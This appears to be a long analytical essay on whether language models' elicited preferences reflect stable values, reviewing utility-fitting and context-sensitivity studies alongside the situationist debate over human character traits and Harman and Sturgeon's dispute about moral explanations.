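Roles changed the utilities far more than wording did. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as American politicians, with prompts such as "You are Joe Biden". The highest correlation between two simulated politicians' utilities was 0.98, for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and the lowest was 0.13, for Sanders and Donald Trump. The same weights can evidently produce nearly unrelated rankings, as one would expect if the rankings belong to personas.

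### Whether a utility function fits too easily

Ajayi and colleagues object that such representations are easy to construct, citing the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's point that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices.

Taken literally, this is too strong. No utility function can reproduce a cycle of preferences, and 500 means and 500 variances are few parameters for 124,750 pairs. If a model chose at random, utilities fitted to some of its choices would predict the rest no better than chance. The largest models' choices can be predicted even when they weren't used in the fitting, and this is a real discovery about those models.

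The objection applies better to what people conclude from the fit. If a model always picked the outcome whose description came first alphabetically, its choices would contain no cycles, and a utility function would fit them perfectly and predict its choice for every unseen pair, even though the model responded only to spelling. Translating the descriptions would reveal this, so rewording tests can rule out some superficial fits, but they would not detect a model that picked whichever outcome people had praised more in its training text.

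Utilities record a model's preferences over particular outcomes. A model that ranks saving a child above receiving a kayak might value human life, dislike kayaks or copy what most people say. To show that it values human life, researchers have to vary how much human life is at stake and check whether its choices change accordingly. It is also unclear whether a single ranking is the right summary of a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports using several.

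### Changing the task

The software logs that Mazeika and colleagues put before their questions were unrelated to the choice. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) made the choice part of a task. Four prompts told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and after the options told it to reason within that task. A fifth, neutral prompt gave only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

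In one experiment, five models compared 15 countries in pairs, answering six questions in each of five contexts. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people, and two were factual (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). Comparing each model's choices on each question between every two contexts gave 300 comparisons. The choices differed significantly in 37% of them, while chance would produce about 5% at the threshold used.

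To check that the differences came from the task, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with paraphrased prompts and with different temperatures. Paraphrasing produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons and changing the temperature did so in 5%, compared with 37% for changing the context on the same model. All five models also shifted in the same direction. Compared with its own average, each ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script and richer countries higher when answering the neutral prompt. An audit that uses only bare questions therefore measures the models near one end of their range.

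Not all of this can be a change in values, because answers also changed on factual questions, such as which of two countries has the higher life expectancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave significantly different answers in 14 of 20 comparisons on these questions, a higher rate than its 19 of 40 on matters of taste. Perhaps a model writing a video script recalls facts less accurately, or infers that its audience wants a surprising answer. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user expects.

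Another experiment repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes about human lives, money, animals, world events, the powers of AI systems and the model's own survival. Here the broad order held across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones). For example, saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above falling into debt.

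Individual outcomes moved within that order. Trhlik and colleagues compared each outcome's rank between each pair of contexts and found a significant shift in 21.9% of the 2,500 comparisons. The average move was 2.5 places out of 50. World events such as nuclear war moved least, with significant shifts in 7% of comparisons, and outcomes about saving animals moved most, with 34%. Even a small move can matter a good deal if it reverses the order of two important outcomes. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three contexts.

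The result that sounds largest concerns exchange rates, or how much one outcome is worth in terms of another. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such rates are stable across the five contexts. In each context, they set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the lowest.

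This figure is less dramatic than it looks, for several reasons. The highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even if the task has no effect, and the typical difference between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55 times. Small changes in utilities near zero can also change ratios a lot. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every ratio with that utility as its denominator doubles. Finally, a doubled ratio of utilities need not mean that a model now trades twice as many lives. Mazeika and colleagues had found that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives saved, and looked for the numbers at which two utilities were equal.

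The rate at which models traded money for a human life also varied, by a median factor of 1.89. This makes a strong case against quoting a single exchange rate for a model, but the case against a stable broad ranking is weak. Whether a model can still be said to hold a value when its answers vary this much with the task depends on what attributing that value predicted.

### Making an option stronger or weaker

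Ajayi and colleagues turned each of a set of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into a ladder of seven statements, ordered from least to most desirable. A ladder about a recession, for example, might run from a deep slump to a mild dip, with the original statement in the middle. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the variations and GPT-5.5 check them, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders. The check for whether each step changed only the intended property was rather lenient. Only nine ladders clearly passed it, and the researchers kept another 115 with inconclusive results unless they failed a different check.

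Each statement then competed against the same 30 comparison statements, ten times in each order. This produces a curve of seven win rates for every pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement, or 3,000 curves for each model. A curve passes the strict ordering test if the win rate never falls as the ladder statement improves. The paper gives this example of a pass:

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75, 0.90

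Replacing 0.65 with 0.48 makes the curve fail, because the fifth statement now wins slightly less often than the fourth.

When Ajayi and colleagues showed models two statements from the same ladder, the models nearly always preferred the better one. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose it 99.0% of the time, but only 41.3% of its curves passed the strict test. When it compared each of the two with an unrelated statement, the better one often did worse. Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, with 80.1% of its curves passing.

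Reasoning here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both ways:

| Model | Curves that pass without reasoning | Curves that pass with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

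Reasoning made the GPT-5.4 family much more coherent and Opus and Nemotron slightly more coherent, but it made GLM-4.5 less coherent. The evidence that reasoning makes models more coherent therefore comes mostly from one family.

Results also varied by subject. Without reasoning, an average of 68% of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. With reasoning, the figures were 89%, 43% and 39%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text, which are sharper over religion than over the survival of species. That is plausible, but only three of the 100 ladders were about personal freedom and only one was about religion, so if that ladder was badly built, it could account for the whole result on religion.

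### Sampling noise and the strict test

With 20 trials, one different answer moves a win rate by 0.05, which is enough to make a curve fail. Suppose a model's true chances of choosing the seven statements are exactly those of the passing curve, and its answers are independent. Two neighbouring statements would then come out in the wrong order about 7% to 19% of the time, depending on the pair, by the binomial distribution. A curve has six such pairs, so more than half of the model's curves would fail. It would score below 45%, much like GPT-5.4 without reasoning, even though its true chances are perfectly ordered.

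The real trials were not independent in this way. Ajayi and colleagues ran all of them at temperature 0 and report win rates mostly near 0 or 1. If a model always repeated itself exactly, 20 trials would contain only two distinct answers, one for each order of the options, and no failure could be due to sampling. Noise could account for most of the failures or almost none, depending on how much each model's answers varied between repeats. The paper's appendix describes a suitable check, which simulates each curve 2,000 times from its observed win rates, but gives no results from it.

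The failures cluster in a few subjects. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise is therefore not the cause, since it would affect all subjects equally. But noise has the most effect where a model's choices are close to evenly split. If every version of a statement wins every comparison, the win rates all stay at 1 and the curve passes. Outcomes about the survival of species could easily be this one-sided, so the clustering does not rule out noise.

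Not every real dip in the win rate reveals a contradiction. When the rate drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the model still prefers the ladder statement to the comparison. The preferences form a contradictory cycle only if that preference reverses, so that the model prefers the improved statement to the original, the original to the comparison, and the comparison to the improved statement.

Even a model whose choices fit the Thurstonian formula perfectly can fail the strict test. In the earlier example, the museum beats the kayak with probability 0.73. Suppose an improved version of the museum outcome has a higher mean, 1.1, but also a higher variance, 1.5, because the model's ranking of it is less settled. Its chance of beating the kayak is then Φ(0.7 / √2), or about 0.69. The improved outcome wins less often than the original, although the model follows a single utility function.

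Passing the test can be equally uninformative, because a curve that stays flat at 0 or 1 passes without showing that the model responds to the strength of the statement. Such a curve can be coherent, since a model should prefer a kayak of any quality to an asteroid impact. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the most passes, but a separate test found a rising trend in only 58.0% of its curves, the lowest share of any model.

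The trend and prediction scores are better evidence on that point. Across all the models, the trend test found a reliable rise in 77.2% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a simple equation to 80% of the data for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. For a pair of trials, one in which the model chose the ladder statement and one in which it didn't, the equation gave the first the higher probability 91.8% of the time. That fell to 66.4% when the researchers shuffled each ladder's steps, so the strength of a statement helps to predict the choice.

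Ajayi and colleagues say that claims of emergent values deserve some scepticism until models pass the strict test nearly every time on every subject. That standard is reasonable for a perfectly coherent agent but too strict for a value, which only has to be a lasting tendency for a consideration to count. An assistant that usually gave more weight to bigger falsehoods would have such a tendency, even if it occasionally reversed the order of two similar ones. The scores fit this looser standard well, but they concern whatever property each ladder varied and do not establish that any particular value, such as honesty, explains the choices.

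### Larger and newer models

Mazeika and colleagues found more coherence in larger models, but Ajayi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Mini passed the strict test more often than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. These results are hard to compare because the strict test measures something different from the absence of cycles, and because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so size distinguishes models less clearly than it used to.

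A more capable model could rank outcomes more consistently within any one task and still change its rankings more between tasks. In the utility experiment of Trhlik and colleagues, the task shifted 12% of the rank comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, probably the most capable.

Developers have since released successors to the main models in all three studies, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Other researchers have also used the utility method. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies it to choices between all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats it with 136 to 168 outcomes in each subject area and includes a simple test of strength, which checks whether saving more members of the same religion, species or country gets a higher utility. Trhlik and colleagues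 cite some direct evidence about context from a more recent model. In Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though only in a narrow scenario about the model's own welfare.

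## Whether dependence on context rules out a value

Trhlik and colleagues found that a model may rank the same outcomes differently in a school essay and in a video script. Findings like this suggest an argument against explaining a model's choices by its values:

1. A value explains a model's choices only if the model acts on it across many different situations.
2. Models' choices shift with the situation.
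3. If a model's choices shift with the situation, the model is not acting on a value across situations.
4. So values do not explain models' choices.

Psychologists and philosophers have similarly argued for decades about whether a person can have a trait such as honesty or compassion if their behaviour depends on context.

### Cheating children and a dropped folder

The best-known early evidence comes from studies of children's honesty that the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published in 1928. They gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Time's *Education Cheater Children* describes tests that May ran on 245 pupils at a Manhattan school. Only 3% cheated while teachers watched them closely, but those willing to cheat did so when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

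A change like this does not by itself count against honesty as a trait. All the children might cheat more when nobody is watching, while the most honest child remains the most honest. The correlation between children's honesty in one setting and in another is more telling, and it was only about 0.23. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) translates this into a probability of under 60% that someone who behaves more honestly than another person in one situation will also do so in the next. People asked to estimate that probability typically put it at about 80%.

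In a 1968 book, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed research on many traits and found that correlations between people's behaviour in different situations were generally low. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that most psychologists accepted by then that the average correlation was low but above zero, though they disagreed about what it meant. Mischel did not think the low correlations disproved personality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes his complaint that readers had wrongly taken his book "to imply that people show no consistencies".

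Gilbert Harman went further in 1999 and suggested that there might be "no such thing as character". *A Response to Harman* reports that he defined a character trait as a broad, stable and long-lasting disposition to act in certain ways. He thought that people who explain behaviour by such traits usually overlook the situation.

Doris opens his case with an experiment by the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin. As people left a phone booth, someone working with the researchers dropped a folder of papers in front of them. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a planted dime in the booth helped pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. Other researchers had trouble replicating this result, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although many other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern.

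Finding the dime may have made every caller readier to help without changing which callers were the kindest. But the effect is still awkward for anyone who explains the helping by compassion, because a dime has no bearing on whether a stranger needs help. Harman and Doris object that people's behaviour depends on things that should not matter and ignores things that should.

Doris concludes that few people have robust traits, which would show in behaviour across very different situations. He accepts local traits, which are reliable only within a narrow kind of situation. A review of his later book, *Lack of Character*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of Henry, who is honest at work but not elsewhere. The reviewer objects that Doris never satisfactorily explains what counts as one situation. Without that explanation, we can't tell how local a trait is, since "at work"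 could be one situation or hundreds.

Local traits are a problem for the first premise if it covers every kind of disposition. Henry's honesty at work can explain why he handed in some cash he found at the office, even if he is dishonest at home. The premise is safer if it covers only values. Values by definition affect many different choices, so honesty only at work would not amount to valuing honesty.

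### Summaries and causes

"Henry is honest" could mean that most of what Henry has done so far was honest. Doris has no serious objection to using character terms as shorthand like this. Such a summary may help us guess what Henry will do next, but it can't explain the acts it summarises, just as a batting average can't explain the runs it is calculated from.

The same sentence could instead mean that something lasting in Henry helps cause him to act honestly. Such a trait would also affect what he would do in situations he never meets. *Skepticism about Character Traits* (Harman, 2009) distinguishes regularities in what people actually do from dispositions that determine what they would have done elsewhere. Harman considers English citizens in the 1930s who would have gone along with the Nazis had they been living in Germany. These citizens have the vice if a trait is a disposition, but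 not if it is only a summary of actual conduct, since they never did go along with the Nazis.

Harman thinks it more reasonable to believe in the regularities than in the dispositions. He also moderated his earlier view, writing that social psychology should make us less confident that character traits obviously exist but does not demonstrate that they don't.

A value is a tendency, so attributing one to a model does more than summarise its past choices. A reply to Harman and Doris can defend explanations that appeal to values only if it supports the claim that traits cause behaviour.

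### Averaging over many acts

Psychologists who defend traits often reply that single acts are poor evidence. One act of cheating may reflect a headache or an easy opportunity, but these accidents tend to cancel out over many acts. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation to expect between two averages, each taken over k different acts, when single acts correlate at r:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

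With r = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 2 / 2.8, or about 0.71.

This is because the variation in single acts has two parts. Lasting differences between people account for a fifth of it (0.2), and everything else accounts for the other four-fifths (0.8). Averaging ten acts leaves the first part unchanged but cuts the second to a tenth of its size, 0.08. Lasting differences then account for 0.2 out of 0.28, which is again about 0.71. This assumes that every pair of acts is equally correlated.

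If scores follow bell curves, two people have about a 56% chance of ranking in the same order on two single acts, and about a 75% chance on two averages of ten acts each. So low correlations between single acts are compatible with large and lasting differences between people, which weakens the argument Harman and Doris based on those correlations.

But averages predict other averages much better than they predict single acts. Even an average over unlimited acts by one person would correlate at only √0.2, or about 0.45, with that person's next act. Doris notes that Seymour Epstein, a leading defender of averaging, admitted that predicting a particular act in a particular situation is "usually hopeless". Doris adds that a good average is not evidence of virtue if none of the situations gave the person much reason to behave badly.

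Averaging therefore supports treating traits as summaries of behaviour. Something must explain why one person's average stays higher than another's, but the explanation could be a lasting feature of their circumstances. An accountant may have an excellent record of honesty only because their books are audited every month.

### Patterns of variation

Averaging also treats differences in behaviour between situations as noise, whereas Mischel and Shoda argue that these differences are part of what makes a person distinctive. Their main evidence comes from a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13, where researchers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how each child behaved when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or punished them with time out.

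The researchers calculated how far each child's behaviour in each situation differed from the norm for that situation. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than most when an adult gave a warning, but less so than most when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive towards friendly children and not especially aggressive after a warning. Mischel and Shoda call these patterns "if... then..." profiles. For example, if an adult warns Child 9, then Child 9 becomes verbally aggressive.

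The correlation between a child's profile on one set of occasions and on another averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk (friendly or helpful remarks). It would have averaged zero if each child had only a fixed level of each behaviour, with random noise around it. All four figures were statistically significant, but the lowest was for prosocial talk, the behaviour closest to a virtue such as kindness.

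Mischel and Shoda found something similar when they reanalysed a study of conscientiousness in 63 college students. Students who saw themselves as consistent were no more consistent across situations than the others. But their profiles had an average stability correlation near 0.5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability.

A profile has more detail than an average, but it is still a summary of behaviour. To explain the profile, Mischel and Shoda propose a lasting internal system that produces it. The system includes a person's ways of interpreting situations, expectations, feelings, skills, goals and values. A value is therefore one cause among several, and its effect on behaviour depends on the others. For example, two employees may both value loyalty, but only the one who interprets a colleague's joke as an attack will respond angrily.

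If a system like this exists, the third premise of the argument is false, because one lasting value can lead to different acts in different situations. But the profiles do not show that people have broad traits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Harman and Doris could accept much of the theory and still deny that most people have the traditional virtues. It also raises the worry that the theory mostly renames beliefs, desires and abilities that common sense already recognises.

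William Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001) instead identifies a trait with the whole distribution of a person's behaviour. Fleeson had people report several times a day how they had just been behaving, for example how talkative or hard-working they had been. Each person's behaviour varied widely, and most people acted like both extraverts and introverts within a couple of weeks. But the centre and spread of each person's distribution stayed much the same from week to week.

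On this view, an outgoing person who spends an evening in silence has not acted inconsistently, because quiet evenings are part of their distribution. The distribution is again a summary of behaviour and does not describe the processes that cause it. Fleeson later added a separate account of those processes.

### When one consideration outweighs another

Harman and Doris also rely on Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. In the standard version, 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. One reply is that these people had some compassion, but obedience outweighed it.

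Another version of the experiment supports this reply. Two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, and participants stopped at that level or one level later. People with no concern for the victim could just as easily have obeyed the experimenter who told them to continue. A summary of what participants did in the standard version would include little compassion, so this reply works only if compassion is a cause that can be present even when other influences outweigh it.

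Kamtekar (2004), in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, similarly attributes inconsistent behaviour to the difficulty of organising one's motives so that they support one another. On this explanation, people who behave inconsistently can still have character traits.

Replies of this kind, if used freely, could protect any trait from any evidence. *Character and Consistency* considers a person whose shyness always keeps their friendliness from showing, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who still calls that person friendly. Someone who gives the Milgram reply can meet that burden, because the reply specifies that compassion should show once the clear order to continue is removed.

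### Shifts that a value predicts

The same requirement applies to language models. Suppose a novelist asks the invented assistant for a scene in which a salesman calls a shower-resistant jacket waterproof. The assistant writes the scene, although it refused to put the same claim in an advert. The scene won't mislead anyone about a jacket they are buying, so we would expect an assistant that values honesty to write it and still refuse the advert.

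A new task can also introduce a competing consideration. If a customer's parcel is late because the packer is in hospital, an assistant that values both honesty and privacy might mention "a staff absence" and leave out the illness, but it should not give a false reason, such as bad weather. A task may also change what the model believes, as the shifts on factual questions suggest.

Other shifts in behaviour count against attributing the value. An assistant might refuse to call the jacket waterproof in a newspaper advert but agree to do it in a radio advert. The claim would mislead customers in either advert, so honesty gives the assistant no reason to weigh the same considerations differently. Like the dime in the phone booth, the medium affects behaviour without being relevant to the value.

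A stable pattern of behaviour expresses a value only if the features that change the behaviour are relevant to that value. The assistant might always refuse to write false claims for newspaper adverts and always write them for radio adverts. This pattern would be evidence of something lasting in the model, perhaps a difference between the newspaper and radio adverts in its training text. It would not be evidence that the model values honesty, because the medium has no bearing on whether a claim is honest.

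Models can all shift in the same way between contexts and still lack a stable value. All five models that Trhlik and colleagues tested ranked poorer countries higher in video scripts. Mischel and Shoda's method would remove this shared shift, because it measures each individual against the norm for the situation. That would help show how the models differ from one another. But if video scripts give no reason to think better of poorer countries, the shift counts against a stable value in all five.

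Researchers can make almost any shift in behaviour look reasonable afterwards, so they should state in advance which features of a task ought to matter, then test the model on new tasks with and without those features. Averaging over tasks can't replace these tests. An average might show that one model is more honest overall than another, but a company that uses a model only for radio adverts needs to know how the model behaves on that task.

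### Assigned roles

Models are easier to test than people in one respect, because researchers can give the same model two versions of a task with no memory of the first, and repeat each version many times. Harman doubts claims about what people would have done in situations they never faced, but researchers can often put a model in those situations and observe what it does.

Roles make the comparison with people much weaker. A child who moves from the classroom to the playground keeps the same memories and upbringing, whereas a single line of a prompt can give a model nearly unrelated preferences, as it did when Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as different politicians. People also play parts. Harman recalls Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a waiter who acts the part of a waiter, and Sartre's claim that people have no fixed character behind such performances. But the waiter can't adopt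 another person's whole set of political preferences at a customer's request.

If the persona holds the value, a prompt that assigns a new role changes which individual is being tested. Comparing the model's answers as Bernie Sanders with its answers as Donald Trump then compares two individuals, and their disagreement is not evidence that either is inconsistent.

If this reasoning covered every change of task, no shift would ever count against a value, because someone could always say that the assistant had turned into a different persona, for example when it began the radio advert. Unlike a request for a radio advert, an explicit instruction to be someone else is independent evidence of a new persona. A task might still change the persona without mentioning one, and researchers could check for this by testing unrelated tendencies, such as politeness, caution and political opinion, during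 the same task. If only the assistant's treatment of false claims about jackets changes, a new persona is a poor explanation.

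## The explanatory test in the debate about moral facts

Even if an assistant's behaviour varies only in the ways that a value of honesty would predict, someone could object that the value explains nothing that other facts don't already explain. Philosophers have argued over an objection of this form since 1977, when Gilbert Harman raised it against moral facts, such as the fact that an act is wrong. Their debate has also clarified how much the counterfactual test can prove.

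### Harman's two cases

Harman sets out the challenge in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of *The Nature of Morality*. He grants that we can test moral principles against our judgements about particular cases. One such principle is that it is always better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse. This principle seems right when a doctor can save either five accident victims or a sixth who is much more badly hurt, but wrong when a doctor could save five patients by cutting up a healthy one and sharing out his organs. Such a test only compares the principle with our own sense of what is right. Harman wants to know whether we can test moral principles against the world, as we test scientific theories.

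He compares two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber (a container in which passing particles leave visible tracks) and thinks, "There goes a proton." An onlooker turns a corner, sees children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and thinks at once that this is wrong. Neither has to work anything out, and both rely on what they already believe. Harman accepts that both thoughts are observations, but he argues that they need different explanations:

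1. Someone's observation is evidence for a fact only if it is reasonable to cite that fact in explaining why they made the observation.
2. To explain the physicist's thought, it is reasonable to assume that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail, as well as that the physicist accepts a certain theory.
3. To explain the onlooker's thought, it is enough to assume that the children were burning a cat and that the onlooker has a moral outlook that condemns this.
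4. Assuming that the act really was wrong adds nothing to the explanation of the onlooker's thought.
5. So the physicist's observation is evidence of a proton, but the onlooker's observation is not evidence of a moral fact.

The fourth step is easy to misread, because "observation" can mean either what someone observes or their observing it. The principle that causing needless suffering is wrong may well explain why burning the cat is wrong, but Harman argues that it doesn't seem to explain why the onlooker thought so. In physics, the theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail and the trail explains the thought, whereas nothing seems to connect the wrongness of burning the cat to the onlooker's thought.

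Harman considers a possible exception, in which the children burn the cat because doing so is wrong. The wrongness would then seem to explain the act, and therefore what the onlooker sees. He replies that the children's belief that the act is wrong explains what they do, whether or not the belief is true.

The challenge allows for non-causal explanations. Numbers don't cause anything we observe, but scientists use mathematics to explain their observations, and this gives indirect evidence for mathematics. Harman finds no observation whose explanation needs a purely moral assumption in this way. He doesn't conclude that nothing is wrong. Cline (2015) points out in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* that Harman answers his own challenge by identifying moral properties with non-moral ones.

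According to the handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, Harman must mean that no explanation of the onlooker's thought that cites moral facts is better than every rival that omits them. He can't mean only that some explanation of the thought leaves out moral facts, because some explanation of the physicist's thought leaves out physical facts too.

### Sturgeon's reply

In 1985, Nicholas Sturgeon replied that people reasonably use moral facts to explain all sorts of events. *Moral Explanations* calls an explanation moral if the part that does the explaining contains a moral term, as in "The injustice of slavery contributed to its demise".

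Two of Sturgeon's examples explain conduct by character. One is that Hitler ordered the murder of millions because he was morally depraved. The other concerns Midshipman Woodworth, a naval officer sent to rescue the Donner Party, a group of settlers stranded in the Sierra Nevada. Woodworth spent his time on his own comfort instead of organising an effective search, because he was "no damned good".

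Sturgeon also uses moral facts to explain a historical change. Slavery was very old, but widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France, and French- and English-speaking North America. According to Pomona College's course notes *Reply to Harman* (2022), Sturgeon's explanation is that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

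Sturgeon applies the counterfactual test by asking whether each outcome would have happened without the moral fact. He assumes that an act's moral properties can't differ unless something else about the act differs too, which philosophers call supervenience. To imagine that Hitler was not depraved, we have to imagine him without the racism, paranoia and self-importance that led to his orders, and then he would not have given them. To imagine that the children did nothing wrong, we have to imagine them doing something else to the cat, such as washing it, and the onlooker would not have condemned that. The moral facts therefore pass the test.

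Moral facts don't pass the explanatory test automatically. Suppose an onlooker sees children burning a cat and condemns it, but hates children and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good. This onlooker would also have condemned them for washing the cat, so the wrongness of burning it would be irrelevant to the judgement. Whether a moral fact is relevant to someone's judgement is usually an empirical question.

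### Whether the argument would undo physics too

Harman could object that Sturgeon changes too much. If we keep the petrol, the pain and the children's amusement the same and remove only the wrongness, the onlooker will still condemn the act.

Sturgeon grants this, but notes that we must then suppose that our background moral beliefs are wildly mistaken, since they imply that any such act is wrong. We can make the same supposition about physics. If vapour trails were not really signs of protons, a physicist who mistakenly believed they were would still see the trail and think, "There goes a proton." The proton would then be as irrelevant to the physicist's thought as the wrongness is to the onlooker's.

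Protons and moral facts both pass the test if we keep our background theories, and both fail if we suspend them. Harman gets a contrast between the two only by trusting the physicist's theory while doubting the onlooker's moral beliefs. Cline reports Sturgeon's complaint that the argument will convince only someone who is already a moral sceptic.

Sturgeon's reply works against the counterfactual version of Harman's argument, but one difference between the physics case and the moral case remains. Physics describes how a proton produces a trail and how light from the trail reaches the physicist's eye. It is much less clear how the wrongness of burning a cat, as distinct from the burning itself, could lead anyone to think anything. The MIT handout lists this among the worries that may lie behind Harman's argument. According to the notes from Pomona College, Sturgeon similarly has trouble explaining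 how we discover which traits make a person bad.

### Properties that accompany the real cause

A property can pass the counterfactual test merely because it accompanies the real cause. Suppose a lorry 4.2 metres high gets stuck under a 4-metre bridge, and all the other lorries in its fleet are 3.8 metres high. Only the lorry's height got it stuck, but being the tallest in the fleet also passes the test if we reason that, had it not been the tallest, it would have been like the others and got through. That reasoning is mistaken, because if we add a 5-metre lorry to the fleet, the 4.2-metre lorry is no longer the tallest but still gets stuck.

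If moral properties supervene on non-moral facts, no possible case has the same burning, pain and motives but lacks the wrongness. We therefore can't use the counterfactual test to determine whether the wrongness explains the onlooker's judgement or only accompanies the facts that do.

Some critics conclude that non-moral facts fully explain moral beliefs. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, Charles comes to believe that Alice is good because she kept her word when it wasn't easy. According to the "exclusion argument", her keeping her word explains his belief, so her goodness adds nothing to the explanation. Every moral belief has a factual explanation of this kind, so moral properties are "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany events without affecting them.

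If applied generally, this argument excludes too much. Alice kept her word by moving her body in certain ways, and those movements explain what Charles saw, so the argument would imply that the fact that she kept her word explains nothing either. Cline reports Sturgeon's point that such reasoning would also make us give up psychological states and DNA, because they too depend on lower-level facts.

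A higher-level property can explain more than its details do, as with the geometry of falling sticks. In another example from Roberts, Donald shouts "This is utter rubbish" during a visiting speaker's talk, and the audience is embarrassed and annoyed. "Donald was rude" would also explain the same reaction if he had used different words or a gesture, but a description of the shout would not.

But "the audience thought he was rude" explains all these cases just as well, and Harman would prefer that explanation. Showing that rudeness explains more than the details of the shout therefore doesn't answer Harman, because he would compare the rudeness with people's beliefs about it.

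### Relevant explanations and the best explanation

Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, argues that the debate between Harman and Sturgeon has concentrated on the wrong question. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts, often rely on inference to the best explanation, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, gives us reason to accept an explanation if no other accounts better for the evidence. So moral facts have to be part of the best explanation, not just relevant.

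Leiter takes two criteria for the best explanation, consilience and simplicity, from the philosopher Paul Thagard. A theory is more consilient the more kinds of fact it explains, and simpler the fewer special assumptions it needs to explain them. Thagard also favours explanations that use familiar mechanisms. Leiter sets this criterion aside as more contentious, though he suspects it would also count against moral explanations.

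Leiter thinks that Sturgeon's explanation of Hitler's behaviour, that he was depraved, is "a repetition of the datum" and tells us nothing about why he acted as he did. He prefers the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson's account, which doesn't cite moral facts. Leiter's objection is fair if Hitler's crimes are the only evidence of his depravity, but weaker if depravity is a lasting trait that also predicts other things, such as how he would treat an ally who was no longer useful.

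Another common example is that honesty produces trust. Leiter points out that people also trust the dishonest. He says Americans trusted their leaders during the Persian Gulf War despite the deceptions of Vietnam and Watergate. An explanation that covered both cases would have greater consilience, and one candidate is that people trust those who seem honest to them. A realist might reply that honesty produces trust other things being equal, but Leiter objects that realists can use this phrase to excuse any counterexample unless they specify which other things must be equal.

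He also argues that historians rarely need moral facts. According to Leiter, standard histories of the end of racial segregation in the United States emphasise black migration from the South, which created northern districts where black voters had real political power. They also cite the frustration of black veterans whom segregation kept from their benefits, and the government's need to win support in Africa and Asia during the Cold War. None of these factors is the injustice of segregation itself.

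But explaining events by people's beliefs leaves open why people have those beliefs. Cline asks why people thought there was racial oppression in apartheid South Africa, and answers that it was plausibly because there was. Similarly, a fraudster may seem honest for a month, but when someone has told the truth for 20 years, people believe they are honest, and therefore trust them, partly because of that record.

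Leiter draws his alternative explanations of moral beliefs from Freud's theory of conscience and from evolutionary theories of altruism. He assumes that Freud was basically right, which he admits is controversial. Even if these theories explain why people have a conscience, they don't by themselves explain why opposition to slavery arose in some countries before others.

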